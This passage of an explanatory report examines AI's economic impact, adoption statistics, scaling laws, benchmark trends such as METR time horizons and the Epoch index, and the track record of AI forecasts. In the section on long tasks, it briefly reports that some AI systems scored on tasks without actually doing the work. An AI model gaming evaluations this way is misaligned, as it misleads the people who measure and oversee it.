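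A doubling would be enormous, but how it feels depends on how long it takes. Over 20 years, it would mean growth of about 3.5 percent a year, which many people would notice but few would call an explosion.

*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion article in The Korea Times, puts manufacturing, law and banking at roughly 20 percent of the American and British economies, and concludes that doubling productivity there would raise total output by only 20 percent. Even this assumes that customers want twice as many legal services and bank loans. If people want everything in the same proportions as before, about 44 percent of the workers in those industries would have to move to other work, such as care and construction, and total output would rise by only 11 percent. If AI did all the work of those industries for free, total output would rise by 25 percent.

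Individual jobs have weak links too. In their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe much office work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. They think AI compresses only the middle layer. If writing code takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes it instant, the engineer can finish at most twice as many projects. Software is a good test because AI is especially capable there and few regulations restrict its use. If deciding and delivering hold back even software engineers, most other professions should change more slowly.

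The argument is weaker on why people must keep the outer layers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that better capabilities alone won't automate these layers, but a more capable system could presumably also ask a client what she wants or test whether a product works. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, concludes that their original essay rests on a prediction that AI won't soon become general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and on a choice by people to keep supervising it even when it would be tempting to stop. Firms and governments could choose differently, so slow change isn't guaranteed even if the prediction is correct.

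Some productivity gains may also cancel each other out. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many filings, the lawyers have produced more but the court still decides one case. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happens in legal services and in scientific research, where competition is intense.

### Is the technology slow to spread, or not good enough yet?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, agrees that AI's economic effects have been small, but he rejects slow diffusion as the explanation. He argues that models have become impressive about as fast as the optimists predicted, but have become useful only about as fast as the sceptics predicted because they still lack abilities that most jobs require. He thinks that if models could work like people, firms would take them on faster than they hire human staff.

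Patel thinks the main thing AI lacks is the ability to learn on the job. At a dinner he describes, a biologist said that part of her work was judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks this reply misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has many other small tasks that change from day to day. A person can learn these tasks from a few corrections, but nobody would build a separate training programme for each one.

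Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias, late 2026) also puts more weight on missing capability. He thinks AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding, plausibly because computers can check the answers, and has made little headway in most other jobs. *Data-centre slowdown*, an October 2026 opinion article in Mint, illustrates this unevenness. OpenAI had just released 722 manuscripts claiming to answer 377 open questions in mathematics, while the writer's bank still had no chatbot that could reliably sort out a problem with a transfer.

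Unreliability can explain why a system that often does brilliant work saves a firm so little. Infante, a software engineer, illustrates this with a firm that translates books. A human translator takes 300 hours to translate a 5,000-sentence book and costs $18,000. Checking a machine's version takes 100 hours and costs $6,000, plus the cost of fixing mistakes. Each wrong sentence that reaches readers costs the firm $50 in lost business, a figure that Infante admits is arbitrary. If redoing a wrong sentence costs as much as having a human translate it from scratch, the costs per book are as follows.

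| Sentences the machine gets right | Human translator | Machine, with a person checking | Machine, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $18,000 | $20,400 | $200,000 |
| 50% | $18,000 | $15,000 | $125,000 |
| 90% | $18,000 | $7,800 | $25,000 |
| 97% | $18,000 | $6,540 | $7,500 |
| 99% | $18,000 | $6,180 | $2,500 |

As the machine improves from 50 to 97 percent, the firm's costs fall steadily, but it still needs a person for about 109 hours per book. Between 97 and 99 percent, it becomes cheaper to publish the machine's version unchecked, and the firm no longer needs a translator. The threshold depends heavily on the cost of a mistake. If each mistake cost $5,000, as it might in a medical text, the firm would keep having people check the translation until the machine made only about one error per book.

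If reorganisation is the main obstacle, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, the effects should remain gradual however good AI becomes. But if the obstacle is reliability or learning, as Patel and Infante argue, a long period of little visible change could end quite suddenly. Slow change so far is therefore weak evidence of how fast it will be later. Infante guesses that the whole transformation might take 15 years, though 10 or 30 wouldn't shock him.

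### What the adoption figures count

People who think AI is spreading at record speed and people who think it is spreading slowly can both cite real figures.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US adults using generative AI, August 2024 | 40% | Any use |
| US working hours spent using it, August 2024 | 0.5 to 3.5% | Time |
| ChatGPT users, October 2025 | 800 million | Use at least once a week |
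| US firms using AI, 2026 | 22% | Any use by the business |
| Large firms expanding their use of AI agents, 2026 | 40% | Firms' own reports |
| Firms reporting any effect of AI on profit, 2026 | 37% | Firms' own reports |

According to a survey cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, 40 percent of adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it rarely, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was only 0.125 to 0.875 percent. Both ends of that range imply that an hour of work with AI produces about a quarter more than an hour without it. At that rate, people would have to use AI for 40 percent of all working hours to raise productivity by 10 percent.

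Working hours are also the fairest comparison with David's figures for electricity, because he measured the share of factory power that motors supplied, not the share of factories that owned one. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, AI was used for a small share of working hours, similar to or somewhat below the share of factory power that electric motors supplied 17 years after Edison's first stations.

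*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the Census Bureau's regular survey. The Bureau had reported just under 10 percent in August 2025, but it had asked only about AI used in producing goods and services, so that figure isn't directly comparable. If the share keeps rising by half a point a month, half of US firms will use AI in a little under five years. If it keeps growing at the same percentage rate instead, that will take less than three years. The survey counts a small shop and a large bank as one firm each, so the share of employees whose firms use AI is probably higher.

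In the AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. They say most of those users were curious people trying it out, and that the number had only doubled a year later. But OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, about one in ten people in the world, so the slowdown they pointed to didn't last.

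Their point about how people use AI is stronger. In August 2025, almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, Sam Altman said that fewer than 1 percent of free users and 7 percent of Plus subscribers used them on a given day. Similarly, most American doctors said they used AI, but this included having it transcribe their notes. The share who asked it for help with a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024. Still, use of the thinking models jumped once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so the obstacle in that case was having to pick the model from a menu, which OpenAI fixed in one release.

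Surveys about profit come closest to measuring an economic effect. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Supporters of the J-curve would expect this while firms reorganise, but so would people who think the agents don't work very well. Profit is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

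These figures show that access to AI has spread quickly but that its use is shallow. They support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that making a product available isn't the same as diffusion, but they don't show that use will deepen as slowly as it did with electricity.

### The diffusion gap

The usual reply is that AI has already spread faster than the personal computer. In the survey behind the 2024 figures, 40 percent of US adults had adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that their owners may have used them for many more hours. The objection about hours is a good one, but the one about price is less convincing, because a low price would only explain why AI spread faster.

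In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimates what he calls the "diffusion gap", the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50 percent chance that it will be under ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He roughly halves that figure because AI has so far spread faster in nearly every way he considers.

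In these estimates, Alexander concedes a lot to the slow view. He thinks there is an even chance that AI able to do nearly all office jobs will arrive by 2034, and an even chance that it will then take another ten years or more to do half of them. But his median estimate for the time between such AI and systems clearly smarter than the greatest human geniuses in most fields is four years. He therefore thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive while firms are still adopting human-level AI. If so, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to the later part of the process, because the technology would change completely before it had finished spreading.

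Like others who expect rapid change, Alexander thinks the gap could be short mainly because AI could manage its own adoption. The main reason he gives that it could be long is regulation, although he notes that regulation has delayed even the self-driving car company Waymo by only about five years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more trouble from institutions, because smarter software doesn't help much when the people who would have to approve it can't agree. They point out that air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

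AI companies still use people to get their products adopted. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor manufacturer John Deere, and Mint reports that Anthropic has launched a joint venture to place its engineers in companies outside the technology industry. This suggests AI can't yet manage its own adoption, at least in large firms. It also shows the companies are working to shorten the delay.

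Narayanan and Kapoor have become more open about what would change their minds. In September 2025 they argued that their framework would hold even if AI began improving itself, because the main obstacles lie outside the technology, but they conceded in a footnote that they would be more likely to be wrong in that case. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. He still doubts that a laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. But this condition makes the slow view depend more on how AI capabilities develop than it first appeared to.

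## Whether gains in capability follow a trend that can be extended

Before a company trains a new language model, its researchers can often predict quite accurately how well the model will guess the next word of a text. They are much worse at predicting what it will be able to do, so forecasters have to choose carefully which trend to extend.

### The scaling law for training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large amount of text. Its training loss is the logarithmic score from earlier, −ln p, averaged over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14 percent.

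When developers use more compute (the total number of calculations in training), the loss falls along a smooth curve:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

C is the compute. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. Even a perfect model couldn't be sure which name follows "They called the baby". The rest of the formula is the avoidable loss. The value of A sets its size and depends on the units of compute, the data and the training method. The exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss, so the absolute gains shrink.

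Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated these numbers in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 models. Their estimates imply an E of about 1.69 and an α of about 0.15 for a developer who best balances model size against the amount of text. Halving the avoidable loss would then take about 90 times as much compute. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in the debate about growth, and three co-authors found that the published numbers didn't fit the original data well. Their corrected numbers for the same formula imply an α of about 0.18, so halving the avoidable loss would take about 50 times as much compute.

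OpenAI tested the law by predicting GPT-4's performance in advance. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it fitted the curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a selection of coding problems. But the same report describes a trend that reversed. Bigger models had been getting worse at judging whether a bet had been sensible regardless of how it turned out, yet GPT-4 got almost every answer right.

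Loss also doesn't capture the gains from training after the first stage. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi discusses the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) that OpenAI published for its own models. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had similar losses, so he concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training, including training models to reason at length. The loss began falling again from GPT-5.3 onward. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during this period and tested on little unseen text, but someone who had watched only the loss would have missed most of what made these models more useful.

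### Why success can come suddenly

Suppose a task has 30 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task about 4 percent of the time (0.9³⁰). At 95 percent per step it succeeds about 21 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds about 74 percent of the time.

| Reliability per step | 3 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
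| 90% | 73% | 4% | about 0 |
| 95% | 86% | 21% | about 0 |
| 99% | 97% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% | 74% |

The same improvement in reliability looks gradual on short tasks and abrupt on long ones. A customer who only wants the 300-step task done would see little or no progress until reliability was nearly perfect, and then a sudden jump. Real tasks are easier in that a system that checks its work can fix some of its mistakes, but harder in that one misunderstanding at the start can spoil every later step.

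### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) collected apparent cases of sudden progress in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They plotted scores against training compute for several model families. GPT-3's accuracy at simple arithmetic stayed close to zero until the model reached about 13 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers), then rose sharply. On MMLU, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 billion or more did much better.

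Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had marked the answers. They supported this in three ways:

- They gave GPT-3 models arithmetic problems and counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, instead of requiring the whole answer to be right. The sudden rise became a steady one. With a larger set of problems, even the small models turned out to get a few completely right.
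- They examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, and found that over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing ways of marking. When they rescored one family of models with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.
- They produced "emergent abilities" in ordinary image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough measure of success.

This explains the shape of many of the curves, but it doesn't solve the forecasting problem. An accountant can't use a sum with only four of its five digits right. To predict when models will get the whole sum right, a forecaster needs a measure that improves smoothly and needs to know what level of it corresponds to success. Researchers have usually found both only after models could already do the task.

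Some jumps also still appear when the measure changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU and on school mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below about 2.2, whatever the size of the model, and then began to rise. On the multiple-choice tests, the same pattern appeared even with the Brier score. Knowing the threshold would help a forecaster, but the researchers had to observe it first.

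In 2024, Schaeffer and other colleagues found another obstacle to forecasting performance on multiple-choice tests. A larger model might double the probability it gives to the correct answer, from 10 to 20 percent, but raise its probability for one wrong answer from 5 to 25 percent. It would now get the question wrong, even though it had learned something about the correct answer. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong answer as well, which is much harder.

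The later evidence is mixed. In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences between about 100 public models, and they predicted some supposedly emergent abilities from weaker models. But in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho (2025) checked 46 tasks and found that scores followed a simple predictable line in only 39 percent of them. Small changes in how researchers ran a test could also reverse the trend. So some abilities are predictable, but nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones.

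### Reading a benchmark on an S-curve

On many benchmarks, scores rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A simple model of this gives each AI system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and makes the chance of a correct answer

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* compares this to chess ratings, with the system playing against the task. If both have the same rating, the system wins half the time. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b. The log-odds on the left side rise by the same amount as ability.

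Converting scores to log-odds supports Todd's point about low benchmark scores. A rise from 2 to 4 percent adds 0.71 to the log-odds and a rise from 10 to 20 percent adds 0.81, while a rise from 10 to 12 percent adds only 0.20.

If a system starts at 2 percent and gains 0.8 in log-odds every quarter, its scores over the next nine quarters will be 4, 9, 18, 33, 53, 71, 85, 92 and 96 percent. A newspaper reader would probably see a failure, then a breakthrough, then a plateau, although the log-odds rose at a constant rate.

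The conversion to log-odds works badly near the ends of a benchmark's range. On a four-option test, guessing gives 25 percent, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect system below 100. A rise from 99 to 99.9 percent is as large in log-odds as one from 10 to 53, but on a test of 1,000 questions it may come from only nine questions. A benchmark is therefore most informative in the middle of its range, and AI systems don't stay there for long. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

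### One trend, three doubling times

METR tries to avoid saturation with its time horizon, which puts easy and hard tasks on one scale of human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs each system six times on each task and fits an S-curve to its success rate. In simplified form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50 percent horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

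The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an AI system. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, a system's 80 percent horizon (the length of task at which it is expected to succeed 80 percent of the time) would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was 26 minutes, about a fifth of its 50 percent horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

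METR (2026) recalculated the horizons in January with 228 tasks instead of 170. It found a doubling time of 196 days using data since 2019, 131 days using data since 2023, and 89 days using data since 2024. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours, a year of growth at these rates would produce horizons of about 58, 110 and 275 hours, respectively.

| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
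|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 58 hours | about 210 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 111 hours | about 770 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 278 hours | about 4,800 hours |

The forecast for two years ahead ranges from about five weeks to more than two years of working time. The range is wide even when the trend is fitted to a single period. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's corrected doubling time since 2023 as 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 104 to 158. Starting from a time horizon of 16 hours, that interval implies a horizon of about 80 to 180 hours a year later.

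The strongest reason to prefer the recent data is that AI companies changed their methods. Training models to reason grew rapidly in 2024, and a trend line that starts with GPT-2 in 2019 averages in a very different period. But the same change is also a reason for caution about extending the recent trend. A company that uses little compute for this kind of training can increase it quickly by taking compute from elsewhere. Once this training takes up a large part of the company's compute, it can grow only as fast as the total. The total is also growing fast, but more slowly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months.

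The choice of tasks also changed the trend. On the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones made the trend line steeper. Together with a smaller selection of models, this cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days without any new progress in AI. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement but probably measure something slightly different.

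A tenfold increase in the time horizon may also be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best systems passed through that easy stretch after GPT-4, whose horizon was about 3.5 minutes, so part of the speed-up may come from the scale itself. The scale can't explain all of it, because the horizon also rose quickly beyond the easy stretch, from 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a doubling time of under four months.

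METR also compared different curves and found that, for models released up to March 2025, steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't use an S-curve for the trend over time because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where growth would stop. This is sensible, but it means that the fitted curve can't be used to predict a slowdown.

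### Why the measure breaks down above 16 hours

To estimate a system's 50 percent horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the system fails. Its January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. When a system can do most of the longest tasks, a few results determine where the fitted curve crosses 50 percent, and that point may be longer than any task in the set. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

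The uncertainty was already very large below that level. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or 11 months of progress at the fastest of METR's three rates and almost two years at the slowest. Metavert also reports that reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks over eight hours illegitimate, because the system had found a way to score without doing the work.

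The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update raise this ceiling. But timing people on long tasks is expensive, and many of the important ones have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that the systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the tasks METR added to test judgement. If AI improves fastest where computers can check the answers, as Hanson suggests, a longer horizon for checkable work may be weak evidence of progress on other work.

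### The level can be wrong while the slope is right

If METR overestimated the time people need for every task by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far this holds. Counting the people who tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would distort long tasks more than short ones and so change the doubling time.

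Windows on Theory suggests that AI faces a "messiness tax" on work outside benchmarks, because real instructions are vaguer and success is harder to define. If the tax divides every horizon by the same number, it delays the trend but doesn't change its growth rate. At a doubling time of four months, even a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 20 months.

Naam thinks the gap is growing. He estimates that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. That would make the benchmark-based estimates 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. He also thinks the real horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected.

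OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The gain on the longer tasks was slightly smaller in percentage points (22 against 23) but larger in log-odds (1.28 against 1.05).

A rough calculation from these four numbers may explain the disagreement. If an S-curve runs through the middle of each range of task lengths, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling in about five months, while the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Two points per curve are far too few for precise estimates, and the 80 percent estimates extend the curve well beyond those points. But the pattern would fit agents that learned to do many long tasks some of the time and still failed unpredictably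 on short ones. A company that can check the results would then see rapid progress, while one that needs dependable work would see very little. Benchmarks wouldn't have shown this difference, because the two horizons have grown at similar rates on METR's own tasks.

Success rates also vary widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

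### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI measures the trend with its *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses an S-curve like the one above to estimate the ability of every system and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Epoch can compare two models that share no benchmark through a third model that shares one with each, and new benchmarks can replace old ones that saturate. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, so a model with a score of 150 isn't 20 percent more capable than one with 125.

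Epoch put the best score at about 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 with o1 in December 2024, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch found that the best score had risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before.

This agrees fairly well with METR's trend. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures depend heavily on coding and other work with checkable answers.

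The trend in Anthropic's version of the index depends on which models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR found a faster pace at the company, by a factor of 1.9 on this index since October 2025, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. thezvi says the figure was about 1.7 before METR added the latest of them.

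The index also depends on statistical choices. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) describes a new version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But Tim H's *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) identifies a weakness at the top of the scale. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so a model of this kind must replace it with a slightly lower score. Choosing 99 rather than 99.9 percent can make a large difference, and the best systems get perfect scores most often.

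### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1 percent to 63

An aggregate score can rise steadily while the score on one of its component tests jumps. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The system has to work out what the controls do and how to win by making moves, and its score depends partly on how many moves it needs. People can solve every game. The best AI score in the foundation's paper was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September.

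Astra's score of 62.7 percent comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. The foundation uses the same harness for every company, so it treats the results as comparable. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model remembers during a long game. The difference came from the software around the model, so a graph of 0.5, 30.2 and 99.9 percent would mix progress over time with a change of harness.

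In log-odds, the rise looks much less abrupt. The increase from 0.5 to 30.2 percent is about 4.5 units in four months, and the increase from there to 62.7 percent is about 1.4 units in six weeks, so both are roughly one unit a month. But three scores from two companies don't establish a trend, and this one would have been useless in March, when the only available score was close to zero and nobody could measure a slope. A forecaster could have said then that the score would eventually rise quickly, but would have had no good basis for saying that it would happen by September.

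### What can be forecast, and what can't yet

Extending a trend works best for a broad index over about a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and adding 15 points a year gives about 166 for September 2026, when Astra scored 167. This isn't a fully fair test, since Epoch estimated the rate partly from later data. The same line gives about 169 for November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. An error of five points in 15 months is fairly small for a technology that changes this quickly, though by Naam's rule it equals a doubling of the time horizon. Broad indices are easier to predict partly because unexpected gains on some tests offset disappointments on others, and because one company's failure matters less when several are competing for the record.

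Forecasters who predict a single ability lose this protection. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns problems that a model must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. An earlier forecast by the same team, based on data from 2019 to April 2026, was that the time horizon for such problems could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The paper's estimate for Astra, made only months later, is in line with the 30 minutes that the UK's AI Security Institute measured on mathematics alone. The estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks and few of the tasks were long. But the forecast was probably wrong by years, even though it extended a trend from seven years of data.

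Breaks in the trend are hard to recognise even after they have happened. Suppose the doubling time suddenly fell from 131 to 89 days. Six months later, the horizon would be about 1.6 times as long as the old trend predicted. METR's upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its central estimate, so a single measurement that uncertain couldn't reliably distinguish the new trend from the old. The gap would take about 11 months to reach 2.3 times. Measuring several models would reveal the break sooner, but only if the benchmark still had tasks they failed.

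## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

The best-known early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, 29 years after the deadline. The theorem came about as late, in 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. Simon also predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do by 1985. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

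In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to those that had already failed. Predictions that kept putting the date about 20 years away for half a century probably weren't based much on evidence.

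Later surveys asked for probabilities, which helps, but the dates were still too distant to check. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey in which the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. The evidence about forecasting skill comes mostly from smaller questions, usually about benchmarks and with deadlines a few years away at most.

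### Exams and an olympiad

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of four benchmark scores from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored about 7 percent. The paper introducing MATH had warned that scores rose so slowly with model size that bigger models alone wouldn't be enough to do well on it.

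Hypermind's forecasters expected a score of about 13 percent on the MATH benchmark by June 2022 and 52 percent by June 2025. Steinhardt found the second figure startlingly bold and wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50 percent. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3 percent in June 2022, so progress predicted to take nearly four years took less than one. On the MMLU benchmark, the forecasters expected about 57 percent by June 2022, and the best model scored about 67.

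In his later review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that the forecasters had given very little probability to scores as high as the first year's results. Their forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. Some of this may be due to the platform, since one user complained that its interface didn't allow wide distributions. But Steinhardt says that he and the other experts he talked to had also expected less progress.

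A larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of these questions have resolved, and four of the AI results surprised nearly everyone. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

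| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters get a logarithmic score of 3.8 and the experts 2.5. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50 percent would get 0.7. The four surprises aren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected, which raised every score in the table.

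The same people who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 320,000 tonnes that year and experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed 10,000. So the forecasters weren't generally pessimistic about technology. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their own subject.

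Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat the trend line either. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, where simple rules do well, so the forecasters did less badly than this comparison suggests. The comparison also doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the olympiad result, since in 2022 there was hardly any trend in olympiad medals to extend.

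Accuracy on the short-term questions did not reveal whose views about the distant future deserve more trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. The forecasters who worried most about AI were about as accurate on the near-term questions as those who worried least.

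### Forecasts one year ahead

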